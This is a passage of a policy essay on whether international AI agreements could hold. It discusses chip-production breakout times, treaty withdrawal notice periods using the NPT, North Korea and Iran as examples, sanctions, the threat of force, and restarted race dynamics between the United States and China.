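More monitoring can compensate, but it costs money. With Gan's illustrative values, after about 19 months deterring a violation costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If it doubled every three, the agreement would be worth its cost for only about 11 months. A cap on chip production could therefore make an agreement last longer.

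Fabs can also shorten the warning time by bringing a follower closer to the leader in computing power. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months, even if it learns nothing more from the leader.

### Notice periods and North Korea

Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council. (Finke gives the notice period as six months, but the treaty text says three.)

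A producer that began switching its lines on the day it gave notice would need five to nine months to make its first ungoverned chips. Unless it had prepared beforehand, this delay would give other states more warning than an NPT-style notice period. The four-month notice period Finke proposes would also be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that time, the departing state would have to remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them, under the supervision of other members. This would take away the fabs that make leaving easy for a chip-producing state. But a state that left to build more powerful AI would have little reason to comply unless it feared how other members would respond. Scher and colleagues concede that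 barriers to withdrawal are difficult to establish in practice.

North Korea shows how a state can get around a notice period. On 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it cited the Team Spirit military exercise and a demand for special inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it had only one day of notice left. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring a state that suspends its withdrawal to start the full notice period again.

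Other governments still had plenty of warning. Inspectors had suspected violations since the early 1990s, and the first nuclear test came almost four years after the second announcement. Diplomacy failed during those years, and the Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test. Warning gives other states time to respond, but they also need an effective response that they are willing to use.

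### Iran and the one-year breakout standard

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on physical limits on the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. By US estimates, these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Turning the uranium into a usable weapon would have taken additional time.

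The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By 2022, US officials estimated the breakout time at weeks. Iran first had to rebuild its uranium stock and install better centrifuges, so the limits still gave some warning after the deal had begun to fail.

An AI agreement could set a similar standard for the chips needed for one forbidden training run:

breakout time = time to switch production + (chips needed − ungoverned chips already held) ÷ yearly output

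In the invented example, where the run needs 100,000 chips and switching takes six months, State C could start the run in about seven months and State B in one year. A one-year standard would therefore require State C to cut its capacity from 1 million chips a year to State B's 200,000. If State C also had 50,000 ungoverned chips, the limit would fall to 100,000 a year. If it had 100,000 ungoverned chips, it could start immediately, and limiting its fabs would not delay the run.

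The standard would also need regular revision, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a run requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the harder problem that a country with AI systems that could automate AI research might have a very short breakout time even with limited computing power. Countries might then have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones, which others would find hard to verify.

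### Tools, markets and sanctions

Losing tool servicing and other foreign inputs is probably the strongest material penalty for a chip-producing state today. But the penalty requires supplier states to act together, and it weakens as the producer stockpiles inputs or learns to make its own tools.

Losing foreign markets would hurt some producers more than others. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty, proposes in a post that members ban imports of AI services from states outside the agreement. American AI companies and TSMC sell a great deal abroad and could lose heavily from such bans and wider trade restrictions. Huawei sells nearly all its accelerators in China, so it would lose little. A broader ban on Chinese goods would hurt China much more, but it would also hurt the countries that imposed it, which makes the threat less credible. Importers would also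 hesitate to cut trade with a producer whose chips they needed.

Broad economic sanctions have a poor record against governments that have already made up their minds. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Russia's economy shrank by only one or two percent in 2022, after Western countries imposed sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, and grew again in 2023. Miller likewise found that sanctions did poorly against nuclear weapons programmes already under way. Sanctions may deter a chip-producing state more effectively before it decides to leave an agreement, but the United States and China have such large economies that other states might doubt they could afford to sanction them.

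### Force, alliances and reputation

The draft treaty would also allow members to use force as a last resort against a state developing superintelligent AI, even after that state had withdrawn. Members could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its AI hardware. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking data centres or fabs in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so the threat of force is least credible against the two states that matter most.

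Allied producers have more to fear from losing military protection. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands all depend to some degree on the United States for their security. American pressure persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to give up nuclear weapons programmes, so it might also keep them in an AI agreement. But if the United States left the agreement, it could use the same pressure to push them to leave too.

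Finke expects great powers to comply mainly for the sake of their reputation, and adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it. It is uncertain whether they will. The American record suggests that reputation is a fairly weak constraint, since the United States has withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Iran deal, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and, twice, the Paris climate agreement.

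### The restarted race

For the United States and China, the strongest reason to stay is probably the race that would follow if either left. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that states with their own computing hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not certain they can stop a rival's project. Domestic fabs make this response easier because the state can expand without a supplier's permission. A state's fabs therefore reduce its own hardware exit cost but increase what its rival risks by leaving.

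The threat works only if the rival believes it. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the side that did not defect has nothing to lose by racing, because defeat is already worth 0. Gan gives defeat some value, since a country that falls behind may still survive. Racing then makes sense only if the strategic position it could regain is worth more than the added cost and danger. It is worth moderately more in Gan's main example. But in another of Gan's scenarios, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let the other side go ahead than race. The leader's threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race less dangerous.

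A higher P(doom) gives a state less reason to leave an agreement, but it also gives the other side less reason to retaliate. A state that noticed this might leave because it expected no response. This possibility qualifies Aarne and Petrie's conclusion that greater danger makes an agreement more stable.

Safety research can make retaliation more credible and the agreement itself more valuable. If the two countries in Gan's model stay in the agreement and verifiably do equal amounts of safety research, a catastrophe becomes less likely. Both countries then gain more by staying, and the agreement remains worth its monitoring cost for about 25 months instead of 19.
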